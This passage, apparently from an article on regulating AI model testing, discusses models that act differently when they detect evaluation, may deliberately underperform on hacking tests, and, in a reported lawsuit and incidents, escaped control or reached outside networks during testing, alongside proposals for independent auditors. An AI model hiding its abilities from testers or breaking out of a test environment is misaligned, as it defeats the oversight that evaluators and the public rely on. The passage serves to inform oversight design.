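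Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. Perplexity could be a useful cross-check. If a model has very low perplexity but does worse on a hacking test than older models with higher perplexity, it may be holding back, or the testers may have failed to bring out its abilities. Either is a reason to examine the model further before passing it.

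Testing is itself dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. According to Focal News, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of a model or a model reached an outside network. An outside body that ran its own tests would need an environment at least as secure as the best company's. If it tested at the developer's site instead, it would rely on the security it was supposed to check.

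Test results would then need to have consequences. Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its auditor, and an evaluator who can lose a customer by failing a model has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead collect a fee and assign the evaluators itself. Models would also have to be tested before extensive internal use, before release, and after substantial changes. A state would struggle to test for nuclear weapons capabilities alone, because the federal government classifies much of the knowledge that testers would need to judge whether a model's answers were correct.
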